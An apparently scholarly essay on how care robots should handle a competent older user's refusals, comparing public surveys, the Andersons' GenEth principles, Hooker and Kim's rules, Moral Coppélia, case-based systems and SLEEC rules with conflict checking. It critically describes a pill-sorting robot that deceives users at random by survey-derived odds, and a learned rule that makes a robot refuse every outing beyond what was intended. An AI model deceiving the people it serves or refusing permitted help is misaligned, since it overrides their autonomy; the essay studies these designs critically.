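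National averages also hide wide disagreement within each country. In the bathroom scenario, the American and Chinese average ratings for going straight in differed by 0.8 points, but individual ratings typically differed from their own country's average by nearly 2 points. Nationality accounted for only about 4% of the variation, and even that may partly reflect age, because the Chinese respondents were on average ten years younger. Setting a robot to "American" or "Chinese" norms would therefore be a poor substitute for asking its user what she prefers.

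### What older people and people who need care think

Most people in these surveys were much younger than the typical care robot user. There is some evidence that age affects the answers, though not always in the same direction.

Schönmann, Bodenschatz and colleagues (2022), in *The Care-Dependent are Less Averse to Care Robots*, asked 1,273 Americans to imagine living in a nursing home where either a person or a robot helped them wash and encouraged them to drink water. Respondents who didn't need care felt less comfortable with the robot than with the person. The 114 who said they needed nursing care were about equally comfortable with both. That group was small and 74% male, and people's comfort with a robot that offers water does not mean they would accept one that insists. Still, healthy people may misjudge what those who depend on care would mind.

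In *Could Robots Help Older People with Age-Related Nutritional Problems?* (2018), older respondents accepted reminders about meals and drinks less often than younger ones did, although the two groups differed little over monitoring and dietary advice. The researchers suggest that a reminder can feel like an order. This finding weakens the case for the rule that a robot should always repeat its request, because that rule came from a sample with a median age of 34.

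More recent studies of older people show what a survey on responses to a refusal should ask about, though they don't settle which responses are acceptable. *Perceived Algorithmic Care Intensity and Older Adults' Autonomy in Community Smart Care* (Huang, 2026) reports an experiment with 233 participants in China, using written scenarios, and a survey of 298 people in communities with smart care services. In the scenarios where automated systems were more heavily involved in care, participants felt less in charge of their lives, partly because the system seemed to decide for them and partly because they felt watched. The survey showed the same pattern. People with better digital skills were less likely to feel that a heavily involved system was deciding for them, but those skills made no clear difference to feeling watched.

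Vanderelst and Willems had respondents judge each action separately. A woman might accept a reminder, a record of her refusals and an occasional message to her nurse if she considered them one at a time, yet feel managed by a robot that did all three every evening. Huang's results suggest that researchers should also ask about the actions in combination.

Older people want some attention from care robots, provided it suits them. Participants in *Facilitating the Emergence of Assistive Robots to Support Frailty* (2025) accepted monitoring if it matched the user's needs and frailty, and wanted a robot to remind users to take their medicine and confirm that they had taken it. For *Applied AgeTech in Real Life* (2026), AARP, the American organisation for older people, collected diaries from 19 adults aged 50 and over and interviewed 12 of them. They wanted AI that took account of their own health,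 limitations and values from the start, instead of treating them as generic users. Those over 80 were the most reluctant to give up control. The AARP study is too small to show how common these views are, but a single rule based on majority opinion is close to the opposite of what its participants wanted.

### From "most people accept this" to "the robot may do this to her"

Suppose a much better survey found that 90% of competent people over 75 would let a robot tell their doctor about repeated refusals. The woman is in the other 10% and has told the robot not to. The survey shows that her view is unusual, not that she is wrong or has consented. Similarly, if nine out of ten people in an office don't mind a hug from a colleague, their colleagues still don't have permission to hug the tenth, who has said no.

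The 90% figure can justify a default setting until she expresses a view, as with Louis's fall alerts, provided that developers explain the setting to her and let her change it. If there is a good reason she can't change it, such as a risk to a neighbour, she is owed that reason and someone to hear her objections. The fact that most people thought it was acceptable isn't enough, because it doesn't reflect her circumstances or show who would be harmed if the robot did as she asked.

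Surveys provide better support for limits on what a robot may do to its user than for permission to override her. One reason is that a user can authorise an exception to a limit that is too strict for her. For example, if a rule forbids the robot from restricting entertainment, she could still ask it to switch off the television until she has taken her tablet. A rule that permits such restrictions too freely harms the users who objected to them, and they can't undo that harm afterwards.

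Other sources also tend to support limits. For *Moral psychology of nursing robots* (2023), Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues interviewed 30 residents of Finnish care homes, with an average age of 80, about a robot that forcibly medicates an unwilling patient. Most reacted with aversion or fear. Many were so concerned about the patient's loss of autonomy that they forgot the nurse was a robot. Some said that a human nurse could at least explain the decision or ask the doctor what the order meant.

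In the first of four experiments, Laakasuo and colleagues gave 135 visitors to a Finnish library a similar story, in which a doctor orders a nurse to medicate a patient who would probably recover anyway. Participants disapproved of forced medication, and rated it about one point lower on a seven-point scale when the nurse was a robot. They judged the robot and the human equally when the nurse respected the patient's refusal. In the later experiments, participants again preferred the nurse to respect the patient. Adults in Portugal and Brazil read a story in which the nurse insisted without using force. They also preferred the nurse to accept the refusal, but judged the robot no more harshly than the human.

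Survey results similarly support a limit on deception. Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, surveyed ordinary adults and ethics experts about a robot that helps an older person sort pills. When the person was doing badly, ordinary people's choices and most of the ethical theories the experts applied supported caution about deceiving her.

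But the case against restraint doesn't depend on these results. If a future survey found that 80% of people would let a robot hold Annie down, a competent patient would still have the right to refuse. Designers can use surveys to confirm that a limit is widely understood and accepted, and may discover one they had overlooked, but public agreement isn't what makes a limit right.

Limits on a robot are not always good for its user. A rule that the robot must never fetch alcohol also restricts Emma, because she can't reach the bottle herself. Public opinion can therefore justify only limits that protect a user from interference. A majority that wants to limit the help she can get is making a decision about her life, and it must justify that decision by more than the number of people who agree with it.

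### The reply: somebody has to choose the rules

Vanderelst and Willems could answer that robots need rules before they enter anyone's home, and that if the public doesn't choose them, an engineer or a company will, possibly in a form outsiders can't inspect. Rules from a survey are at least written down, and developers and users can examine and adjust them. Vanderelst and Willems also describe survey results as boundaries within which a robot may operate, and present surveys as a complement to other methods.

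There is a good argument for basing a robot's rules on a published survey rather than leaving the choice to manufacturers. A published survey would make it harder for a company that sells robots to health insurers to pass off persistent reminders as a medical necessity. It also makes mistakes easier to find. For example, anyone can see that the rule requiring the robot to always take some action goes beyond the survey answers, which would be much harder to spot inside a trained model.

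Legitimacy is harder to establish. Vanderelst and Willems say that the people consulted should include patients, their families, carers and health professionals, but their sample contained few health workers and nobody over 67. They presented the study as an exercise, so this doesn't count against the method. A larger study could recruit the right people and report each group's answers separately, so that relatives or staff didn't outvote users. Even then, a fair procedure could legitimately settle only questions that belong to the group, such as when a shared robot visits a care home's lounge, and not personal ones, such as whether a resident takes her tablet.

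In 2016, before they had any results, Vanderelst and Willems wrote for Robohub that users might need to tune their robots substantially before deployment if answers to their survey varied widely. The answers did vary widely on whether a robot should report a refusal when the condition is mild. A developer could therefore ask each new user the survey's questions when the robot arrives, show her what other people chose, and program the robot with her own answers.

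## Principles learned from ethicists' verdicts

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, think robots should learn from ethicists rather than the public. Susan Anderson told the Great Bend Tribune, in *Will your family robot share your family's values*, that ordinary people's behaviour is "a pretty bad record" to learn from, and that ethicists are better judges because they have more experience. Since the mid-2000s the couple have written programs that look for a general principle behind ethicists' verdicts on particular cases. In one of their main examples, a patient refuses her medicine and a robot must decide whether to notify an overseer, such as a nurse or doctor.

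### Scoring a refusal

The Andersons start from the philosopher W. D. Ross's idea of a prima facie duty, which is binding unless a stronger duty overrides it. Ross gave no general rule for deciding which duty is stronger, and the Andersons hope to find one by computer.

In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, Anderson and Anderson describe each action by a list of numbers, one for each duty. The number is positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. Suppose a patient refuses her medicine and will come to harm unless she takes it now. Notifying the overseer scores +1 for preventing harm and −1 for respecting autonomy, while accepting her refusal scores −1 and +1. Subtracting the second pair from the first gives (+2, −2), so notifying is two points better for preventing harm and two points worse for respecting autonomy.

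These numbers don't show which difference matters more, so the Andersons rely on ethicists' verdicts about cases. In *GENETH* (Anderson and Anderson, 2013), they work through three cases and add a duty to do good. Each number in the table is the score for notifying minus the score for accepting the refusal.

| What the medicine does | Preventing harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy | Verdict |
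|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents harm | +2 | 0 | −2 | Notify |
| Makes the patient a little more comfortable | 0 | +2 | −2 | Accept the refusal |
| Removes debilitating symptoms | 0 | +4 | −2 | Notify |

At first, the second and third cases had the same scores but opposite verdicts. The Andersons' program, GenEth, detected the contradiction and prompted the ethicist to change a verdict or find a difference between the cases. The ethicist widened the scale for doing good, so that a large benefit scored 2 instead of 1. Because the ethicist adjusts the scores until they fit the verdicts, the scores are not independent measurements.

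### How GenEth finds a principle

GenEth uses inductive logic programming, a type of machine learning that finds logical rules from examples. Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, describe the procedure:

1. Each verdict gives the program a positive example, such as "notifying is better than accepting". The program swaps the two actions to make a negative example, since accepting can't then be better than notifying.
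2. It begins with a rule so loose that every action counts as better than every other. The rule is a list of minimum differences, one for each duty, all set as low as possible.
3. It raises these minimums until none of the negative examples satisfies the rule.
4. If a positive example no longer satisfies the rule either, the program adds an alternative list of minimums to cover it. It stops when the rule covers every positive example and no negative one.

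For the refused medicine, GenEth found that one action is preferable to another if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- It is at least 1 point better on preventing harm.
- It is at least 3 points better on doing good.
- It is at most 1 point worse on preventing harm, at most 3 points worse on doing good and at most 1 point worse on respecting autonomy.

The first condition makes the robot send a notification when the patient would be harmed, and the second makes it send one when she would lose a large benefit. The third makes it accept her refusal when she would lose only a little comfort.

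Anderson and Anderson prefer this method to statistical ones because it can learn from a few examples and people can read the result. If a nurse asks why the robot reported a refusal, it can cite the condition that applied and the original case behind it. The ethicist can also add cases. For example, the Andersons' ethicist thought the robot should notify the overseer if a patient didn't respond to a reminder at all, even when only her comfort was at stake.

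### When the robot would report the woman

One missed blood pressure tablet does almost no harm, so the robot would score it 0 for harm and at most 1 for lost benefit, and would accept the woman's refusal. It would report any refusal that scores a full point for harm. The outcome therefore depends largely on who decides when a growing risk counts as a point of harm, and how they decide.

A stroke would be a serious harm, but in the earlier invented example, a year without the tablet raises its probability by only one percentage point. Anderson and Anderson leave it to whichever part of the robot's software sets the scores to account for probability and time. If a designer scored the severity of a stroke and ignored its probability, the robot would report the woman on the first evening.

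In EthEl, an earlier reminder program by the Andersons, the overseer entered the greatest harm that could result from missing a medicine and how many hours that harm would take to occur. The program raised the harm score as the hours passed. This suits insulin well. Suppose a designer applied the same idea to blood pressure tablets and entered one point of harm, building up steadily over a year of missed doses. After about six months, notifying would score +0.5 for preventing harm and accepting her refusal would score −0.5, a difference of 1, so the robot would start reporting her refusals. If the designer had entered 60 days instead of a year, it would start after 30. The principle is the same in both cases, so the number of days entered determines how long her refusals stay private.

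The condition about harm poses a more serious problem for a competent user. It doesn't mention autonomy, so the robot would report a harmful refusal however well the patient understood it. None of the three cases specified whether the patient understood her refusal. *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (Hooker and Kim, 2018) quotes the Andersons' earlier principle for health workers, which did take autonomy into account. It called for challenging a patient's decision if the decision wasn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause any harm or forgo a large benefit.

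Adding one more case could restore the distinction. Suppose an ethicist scored an informed, competent refusal at 2 for autonomy instead of 1, and judged that the robot should accept it despite one point of harm. Notifying would then be 2 points better on harm but 4 points worse on autonomy. To fit this verdict, GenEth could limit the harm condition to actions at most 3 points worse on autonomy, and add a condition favouring any action at least 3 points better on autonomy. The robot would then accept the woman's refusal even if accepting it scored a point for harm. The method can therefore protect a competent user, but only if someone includes a case like hers.

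### From a principle to a robot

In *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (2017), the Andersons and the roboticist Vincent Berenz apply the method to a Nao, a humanoid robot just under two feet tall, and give it seven duties. It should prevent harm, do good, respect the patient's autonomy, keep its commitments, stay ready for work, avoid leaving the patient without interaction and prevent her from being immobile for too long. It can charge its battery, remind the patient, engage with her, warn her, notify an overseer or look for tasks. Inputs such as "low battery" and "refused medication" determine how each action scores on each duty. The robot ranks the actions by its principle, carries out the best one and updates the ranking as the situation changes.

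In one example, a reminder ranks highest because it scores +1 for keeping commitments. It scores 0 for autonomy, while warning the patient scores −1 and notifying an overseer scores −2. If reminders always scored 0 for autonomy, the ninth in an evening would count as no more intrusive than the first. Designers could correct this by lowering the autonomy score each time the patient refuses.

Anderson and Anderson also imagine a similar robot in a care home. It reminds a resident to take his medicine, but he is busy talking and says he will take it later. Because the medicine would only make him more comfortable, the robot accepts this and goes to fetch a book for someone else. It later reminds him again, because a doctor has indicated that he will soon be in a lot of pain without the medicine. When he ignores the reminder, the robot explains the problem, gets no answer and tells a nurse. Telling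 the nurse seems reasonable, but the resident never clearly refuses the medicine. If he had said that he understood and preferred the pain, telling the nurse would be much harder to justify.

*A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes versions of the system in simulation and on a physical robot. A working robot shows that a principle of this kind can control a machine, but the Andersons needed another test to find out whether its decisions were good.

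### The Ethical Turing Test

The Andersons' "Ethical Turing Test" compares a program's verdicts with those of ethicists. It adapts Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine's intelligence by whether its conversation could pass for a person's. To test GenEth, the Andersons gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, patients' decisions about treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. About 60% of the questions came from cases GenEth had learned from, and the rest were new to it.

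The five ethicists gave the same answer as GenEth 123 times out of 140, or 88%. But one of them was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with GenEth every time. The other four agreed with it on 95 of 112 answers, or 85%, with individual rates ranging from 75% to 89%.

Anderson and Anderson stress that a majority of the five ethicists agreed with GenEth on every question. This is weaker evidence of consensus than it sounds, because on six questions the majority depended on the project's own ethicist. There were 17 disagreements with GenEth, spread over 11 questions, with no more than two on any question, so two ethicists must have disagreed on each of six questions. The project's ethicist never disagreed, so the four outsiders split evenly on those six.

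The ethicists disagreed most about whether a health worker should try again to change a patient's mind about treatment. Anderson and Anderson think robots are unlikely to handle such a sensitive matter, and are encouraged by the clearer agreement about medication reminders. But the two are hard to separate, because a robot that offers the woman her tablet again after she has refused it is trying to change her mind.

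Daniel Estrada, who teaches ethics at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told the Great Bend Tribune that he dislikes moral Turing tests in general because a machine can too easily fool people. This is less of a concern with GenEth because anyone can read its principles. A greater weakness is that the test measures only agreement, and five ethicists who agree can still be wrong.

### Should a robot rely on ethicists' intuitions?

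Hooker and Kim object that an intuition isn't an argument and that morally irrelevant details can influence it. The Andersons took the view that notifying an overseer violates a patient's autonomy from a book. Hooker and Kim checked the book and found no justification beyond its two authors' opinion. They also say that professional ethicists' intuitions are much like everyone else's. Their evidence is indirect, as they acknowledge in a footnote, because the research they cite is about whether ethicists live up to their own beliefs.

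The Andersons could reply that any moral theory must at some point be tested against judgements about cases. If a theory implied that the woman should be held down and given a tablet, it would be wrong however elegant its derivation. Their method also makes the judgements visible, so a critic can dispute a particular verdict.

Relying on ethicists is harder to defend. Someone has to select them, and the robot might learn a different principle from a different panel. Ethicists may well be better than most people at noticing when two verdicts are inconsistent, but neither they nor a cardiologist has special authority on how much dizziness matters to the woman. If they decide that her tablet offers a "considerable" benefit, they have partly decided for her how much the dizziness matters.

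Where ethicists disagree, the Andersons think that machines should not make the decision. GenEth can help to locate the disagreement by showing whether the ethicists have different considerations in mind, score them differently or give them different importance. Hooker and Kim answer that a robot may have to act anyway, and that not choosing is itself a choice. In the tablet example, if the designers leave out notification because ethicists disagree about it, the robot will keep every refusal private. But an obvious way to settle the matter in her case is to ask her beforehand.

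Hooker and Kim's other main objection is that the scores don't protect autonomy properly. They imagine a company that gives false evidence against a manager, sending her to prison, because this will benefit ten thousand shareholders. They argue that the Andersons could condemn this only by scoring the violation of her autonomy at −10,001, although −2 would be enough if there were only one shareholder. Her autonomy shouldn't be worth more just because more people would profit from violating it.

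This calculation assumes that the robot adds up its scores, whereas GenEth's principle compares each duty with a threshold. But the objection does reveal a flaw in the medication principle, under which an action at least 3 points better on doing good counts as preferable no matter how badly it violates autonomy. An ethicist could fix this by adding cases in which a large benefit doesn't justify the violation, much as the case of the informed refusal would limit the condition about harm.

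### Rules based on reasons

Hooker and Kim propose deontological rules, which judge an action by whether it follows from acceptable principles instead of only by its results. They argue that every action rests on reasons, so a programmer can write each instruction as "if these reasons apply, do this". Each instruction must then pass three tests.

- **Generalization.** The programmer must be able to believe rationally that the reasons would still hold if everyone who had them acted the same way. A man who steals a watch because he can get away with it fails this test, since shops would lock up their watches if everyone did so.
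- **Joint autonomy.** The instruction must not interfere with other people's coherent plans. Pulling a woman back from an empty road interferes with her plan to cross when no cars are coming. Pulling her out of the path of a car she hasn't noticed does not, because she never planned to cross in front of one.
- **Utility.** No other available action that passes the first two tests should be likely to do more good.

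By these tests, notifying an overseer does not in itself violate a patient's autonomy. She may not want him to know, but Hooker and Kim say that a preference isn't a plan, and the message doesn't stop her from doing anything. They also assume that notifying him does more good than not notifying him. Their rules therefore seem to favour reporting a refusal even if it makes her only a little less comfortable, which is the opposite of the Andersons' verdict.

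If, however, the institution punishes refusals by withdrawing privileges the patient plans to use, the robot may report her only if she has given informed consent to this arrangement. Staff must make sure she understands it, preferably by talking to her rather than handing her papers to sign, and she must have a realistic alternative to agreeing.

These rules clearly forbid the robot to withhold the woman's book unless she has agreed, because doing so interferes with her plan to read. They protect her much less from a message to her daughter. That is hard to accept, because deciding who knows about her health is part of running her own life. She may also start taking the tablet just to avoid a worried phone call.

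Hooker and Kim might say that this objection relies on intuition, which they set out to avoid, but their own method also needs judgement. For example, they don't define "interference", and assume that the idea is clear enough for practical purposes. Reasonable people will disagree about whether a third reminder interferes with a quiet evening.

### Adding up the principles

Pontier and Hoorn developed a moral reasoner that does add up scores. Pontier, Widdershoven and colleagues, in *Moral Coppélia*, explain that it treats the four principles of medical ethics as goals and gives autonomy the most weight, followed by non-maleficence, beneficence and justice. The formula is

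morality of an action = sum over all goals of (how far the action serves the goal × importance of the goal)

In simulations of six real medical cases, the reasoner reached the same conclusions as expert ethicists. With so few cases, several different sets of weights might have produced the same conclusions. The Andersons' three verdicts about medicine, for example, also fit a weighted sum in which preventing harm counts 3, respecting autonomy 2 and doing good 1.5. The Andersons chose rules partly because they had shown in earlier work that simple weights can't capture every relationship between duties. In a weighted sum, enough benefit can always outweigh autonomy, but a rule can limit this.

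Pontier and colleagues' treatment of autonomy is more original. They distinguish negative autonomy, or freedom from interference, from positive autonomy, the ability to make a considered choice. Each ingredient has a value from 0 to 1:

- positive autonomy = information × cognitive functioning × reflection
- negative autonomy = weighted sum of privacy, mental integrity and physical integrity
- autonomy = positive autonomy × negative autonomy

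In an example with invented values, the woman is thinking clearly but underestimates the tablet's benefit, so information is 0.5 and everything else is 1. If the robot accepts her refusal without comment, her autonomy is 0.5. If it explains the true figure, information rises to 0.9, but the slight intrusion lowers mental integrity to 0.9. With equal weights, negative autonomy is 0.97, and her autonomy rises to 0.87. If the robot messages her daughter instead, her privacy and autonomy both fall to 0.4. This ranking is sensible, and a single score for "respecting autonomy" could easily hide the difference between explaining and reporting.

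Multiplication works poorly for people with dementia, however. If a resident's cognitive functioning is 0, so is her autonomy, whatever the robot does. Filming her in the bathroom would then count as no loss under this principle, although it may still distress her. The distinction can also support coercion. When the researchers applied the model to cases from Dutch medical courts, its results matched the judges' decisions, which had sometimes put a patient's long-term ability to choose ahead of her immediate freedom. That may be right for someone in a severe psychiatric crisis, but a designer could misuse the same argument to justify pressuring a competent woman to lower her risk of a stroke.

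### Stored cases and human teachers

A robot can store cases and look for the one most like its present situation, instead of extracting one principle from many verdicts. In *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Arkin and colleagues designed such a system for a Nao robot that helps an older person practise sorting pills. The robot must decide whether to give an honest assessment or false encouragement. The cases come from surveys of 100 ordinary adults and 22 ethics experts, and the researchers grouped the experts' answers under five ethical theories, including utilitarianism, Kantian ethics and the ethics of care.

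Someone selects in advance either a theory or the ordinary adults' answers. The robot then checks whether the person is sorting acceptably and whether she is calm or frustrated, and finds the closest case. It chooses at random between honesty and deception, with probabilities taken from the survey. If 70% of the relevant respondents had favoured honesty, the robot would deceive the person about three times in ten.

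Unlike GenEth, this system does not need ethicists to agree. But someone still has to pick the theory, and because the system chooses at random, disagreement among respondents leads it to treat the same person inconsistently. In the tablet case, it might keep the woman's refusal private on Monday and report an identical refusal on Tuesday. She would find it hard to predict what such a robot will do, or to trust it.

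*Care Robots Learning Rules of Ethical Behavior* (Dyoub, Costantini and Letteri, 2022) also uses inductive logic programming, but its robot learns while it works. In the paper's example, a care home resident asks a robot called Hal to take some insulin from another resident, Dave. The situation is new to Hal, so it consults a human teacher, who asks whether Dave is diabetic. From six labelled observations, Hal learns a cautious rule that taking insulin from someone is unethical unless the person is known not to be diabetic.

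Hal also learns not to help residents leave their rooms while they have COVID-19. When another resident asks for help getting to the gym two days after testing positive, it refuses and explains why. The rule covers every outing, so Hal would also refuse to take her to an empty garden until the teacher supplied a case that showed the difference. Until then, an infected resident who couldn't walk alone would have to stay indoors because of a gap in the robot's training.

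Dyoub and colleagues consider the shortage of training examples one of their main challenges and hope to collect many more. A local teacher knows the home and its residents, but may also pass on the staff's habits. If the teacher always thinks a nurse should be told about a missed tablet, the robot will learn to report every one without anyone having asked the residents.

They also want future robots to learn each user's preferences and check whether these are ethical before acting on them. This check makes sense when a user wants someone else's insulin. But the woman who refuses her tablet isn't asking the robot to do anything to anyone else, and if the robot applied the same check to her refusal, it would respect her decision only if the principles it learned from the ethicists allowed it.

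## Rules with stated exceptions, checked for conflicts by software

A robot that learns from ethicists' verdicts protects a competent user only if its training cases include one like hers. Developers can instead write the exception into the rule, as they do with SLEEC rules, which researchers at the University of York developed to capture social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. Each rule states what the robot should do when something happens, then lists exceptions, called defeaters. Each defeater begins with "unless" and gives the circumstances in which the robot should do something else. Because the rules follow a strict format, software can check whether they contradict each other before the robot enters anyone's home.

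### How a group writes a rule

Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, propose that users, carers, lawyers, ethicists and engineers write the rules together, in five stages:

1. They list the principles that matter for this robot in this setting, such as autonomy, privacy and avoiding harm.
2. For each principle they find something concrete that the robot can detect or do, called a proxy, and draft simple rules. If the robot recognises speech, for example, the user's spoken assent can stand in for autonomy.
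3. They look for ways in which each draft could harm or offend someone, or break the law.
4. Where two principles call for different actions, they decide which matters more in that situation.
5. They record the decision as a defeater, note how the rule now affects each principle, and go back to stage 3 in case the new version has created new problems.

Like the Andersons, Townsend and colleagues start from W. D. Ross's unranked duties, and they add principles from law, professional codes and cultural practice. But they have the group judge importance afresh in each context instead of looking for a general formula that settles every conflict. Privacy might therefore prevail over autonomy in one rule and give way to it in another. If the group fails to agree, Townsend and colleagues still think it useful to establish exactly where people differ.

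The main example is a robot that helps someone dress at home. It has cameras and a microphone, can open and close the curtains, and can call a remote support team. In the first draft of one rule, the robot opens the curtains when the user tells it to. This respects her autonomy, but she may be half dressed, so the group adds an exception, called a defeater, to protect her privacy. If she is undressed, the robot leaves the curtains closed and tells her why. On the next pass, someone points out that this refusal could upset her badly, so the group adds a second defeater. If she is undressed but highly distressed, the robot opens the curtains after all.

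Writing the rule out like this makes every trade-off visible, including a questionable one. The robot will open the curtains for an undressed woman if she panics, but not if she calmly asks for daylight. A calm request is at least as good a sign of what she wants, and people are normally free to give up their own privacy. It would be better for the robot to point out that she is undressed and ask whether she still wants the curtains open, which would be soft paternalism at most.

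### Two sensible rules that clash

The current rule language appears in a March 2026 paper by Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*. A rule has this form:

when [event] and [condition] then [response] within [time], unless [condition] then [other response]

An event, such as a smoke alarm going off, happens at a particular moment. A condition, such as whether the user is busy, is something the robot can check whenever it needs to. The time limit, the conditions and the "unless" part are optional.

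Calinescu and colleagues illustrate the language with ALMI, a prototype mobile robot with an arm, meant for someone with mild cognitive and physical impairments. It fetches ingredients, talks the user through cooking pasta, and calls for help in an emergency. One of its rules says that at mealtimes it should tell the user within 10 minutes, unless she is occupied, in which case it reminds her later. Two others deal with emergencies:

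- Fire rule: when the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- Fall rule: when the user is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless she does not assent, in which case do not call for 4 minutes.

Each rule is reasonable by itself. The fall rule gives more weight to a refusal than most people did in the focus groups about Louis. They wanted the robot to call for help even if he had told it not to. But the fall and fire rules conflict if the user falls in the kitchen and refuses help, and a minute later the pan she left on the stove sets off the alarm. The fire rule requires a call by the third minute, but the fall rule forbids one until the fourth.

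A little algebra shows when this happens. Let the fall occur at time 0 and let the ban last p minutes, so that the robot may not call between 0 and p. The alarm sounds at time s, at or after the fall, and the robot must call within d minutes, between s and s + d. It has no permitted moment to call if that whole window lies inside the ban, which is the case when

s + d ≤ p

In ALMI's rules, p is 4 and d is 2, so any alarm in the first two minutes after the fall creates a conflict. If the alarm sounds three minutes after the fall, the robot can wait until just after the fourth minute and still meet its deadline at the fifth. The rules don't conflict in this case, but they make the robot wait for a minute during a fire.

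The conflict disappears if the ban is shorter than d, because s + d is then always greater than p. Calinescu and colleagues suggest cutting the ban to one minute. But the ban protects the user's refusal, and a shorter ban protects it for less time after every fall, including falls without a fire. After that minute, nothing in the fall rule stops the robot from calling for help that she has just refused.

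The shorter ban also doesn't resolve the conflict when the alarm sounds before the fall. For example, the user might fall and refuse help a minute and a half after the alarm, before the robot has called. The robot then has half a minute left to call, but the one-minute ban forbids it from calling during that time.

Both problems go away if the fire rule overrides the fall rule. Calinescu and colleagues mention this kind of priority when they explain how ALMI's software would enforce the rules. The override is also easier to justify, because a woman who declines help after a fall has said nothing about a fire, and a fire can kill her neighbours. When there is no fire, her refusal still applies for the full four minutes.

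### What the checking software looks for

Two kinds of software can find such clashes. A model checker explores the sequences of events that a set of rules allows, and the version for SLEEC rules compares the rules two at a time. LEGOS-SLEEC checks all the rules together. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) explains that LEGOS-SLEEC translates each rule into a logical formula, then searches for a timeline (a list of events and when they occur) that satisfies all the formulas. If no such timeline contains a fall, a refusal and an alarm one minute later, the rules conflict.

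The same search can uncover other problems, such as redundant rules. The software looks for a timeline that breaks one rule and obeys all the others. If there is none, that rule adds nothing to the others.

| Problem | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | In some situation, the robot cannot obey every rule | The alarm sounds a minute after a fall for which the user has refused help |
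| Redundancy | The other rules already guarantee what this rule requires | One rule allows 30 minutes to open the curtains, and two others together make the robot open them within 20 |
| Insufficiency | The robot can obey every rule and still do something the group wants to prevent | The robot tells a daughter about a refusal because no rule forbids it |
| Over-restriction | The robot cannot do something it should be able to do without breaking a rule | The robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave within 15 minutes of calling, so it cannot stay with the user for half an hour |

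ALMI's fall rule is also over-restrictive, and this could be fatal. An unconscious person can't assent, so the robot would treat her silence as a refusal and not call for help. Calinescu and colleagues limit the ban on calling without assent to users who are responsive. The robot therefore needs a new ability to ask "Are you okay?" and recognise whether anyone answers.

The checks for insufficiency and over-restriction work only if somebody first describes the outcome to prevent or preserve. For example, the software could detect that ALMI abandons unconscious users only because somebody had specified that ALMI should be able to call for help for them.

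Feng and colleagues tried LEGOS-SLEEC on nine systems, including ALMI and a dressing robot. Small teams of engineers, joined by an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist, wrote 233 rules, which contained 62 problems. This is good evidence that careful people write inconsistent rules and that software can help them find the inconsistencies. It is weaker evidence that an older user or her daughter could use the tool, because the people who wrote the rules also co-wrote the paper.

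Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, report that typing errors and undefined terms frustrated some users, and that the software's explanations included irrelevant details that made the cause of a problem hard to find. For the conflict between ALMI's rules, the software listed 15 measurements, of which three mattered. A newer version shows only those three. A philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer all solved problems faster with it, though a test with four people is very small.

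The model checker can also compare the robot's design with its rules. Calinescu and colleagues imagine that engineers let ALMI finish its current task before responding to an emergency. The checker produces a counterexample in which the user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients, and the robot takes more than four minutes to call for help. An engineer might easily miss this delay because each part of the design looks harmless.

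### Following the rules while the robot works

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that applies SLEEC rules to a robot while it operates. The paper's example is a humanoid that helps people with diabetes exercise and keep to a diet in a rehabilitation centre. The program monitors the situation, works out which rules apply and sends the required actions to the robot, which then drops any conflicting plans. This adds about 76 milliseconds.

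In 750 simulated situations, the program chose the expected action every time. De Sanctis and colleagues derived the expected actions from the same rules, so the result shows that the program follows its rules, which an AI model planning a robot's actions may not do. It doesn't show that the rules are good. They also gave the program the conditions directly, so they didn't test whether a robot could detect that a patient was tired or upset.

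Some of the rules are quite paternalistic. If a patient asks for food between meals, the robot explains why she can't have any, unless her blood sugar is low. Then it gives her an approved snack and informs the nurse. If she wants something outside her diet at lunch, it explains why she should keep to the diet and brings the planned meal. It brings a different approved dish only if her exercise results allow this or she is particularly distressed.

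De Sanctis and colleagues acknowledge that these rules restrict autonomy and dignity. But neither rule distinguishes a patient who has forgotten her diet from one who understands it and wants a biscuit anyway. As with the curtains, becoming upset helps her get what she wants more than making a considered decision does.

Four computing academics who had published on SLEEC methods reviewed the rules. They disagreed about the purpose of a defeater, or exception, that stops the robot from sharing a patient's data without her consent. Two thought it protected her autonomy, while another thought it reflected a legal requirement. De Sanctis and colleagues adopted the legal interpretation. The robot behaves the same way under both, but a designer who regards consent as a legal formality may later be more willing to drop it wherever the law allows.

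When a rule has several exceptions, "unless" can be interpreted in two ways. In Calinescu and colleagues' language, the last exception whose condition is true prevails. In De Sanctis and colleagues' program, an exception counts only if all the earlier ones in the list also apply. Under their mealtime rule, the robot reminds a patient to eat, with three exceptions in this order: if she is asleep, it wakes her gently; if she is in dreaming sleep, it lets her sleep and informs the nurse; and if her blood sugar may fall dangerously low, it alerts the nurse. If she is awake and her blood sugar may fall dangerously low, the robot alerts the nurse under the first interpretation, but only reminds her to eat under the second, because she isn't asleep.

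### A patient who withdraws her consent

Some rules conflict because a person's wishes conflict with a judgement about her safety. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, February 2026) describes a network of body sensors that monitors a patient's vital signs and detects emergencies. In one example, the patient asks the system to stop monitoring her while it rates her risk as high, and she doesn't agree to anyone being told. One rule requires the system to notify a caregiver, and another forbids it. Apart from the level of risk, she is in much the same position as the woman who refuses her tablet and wants to keep the refusal private.

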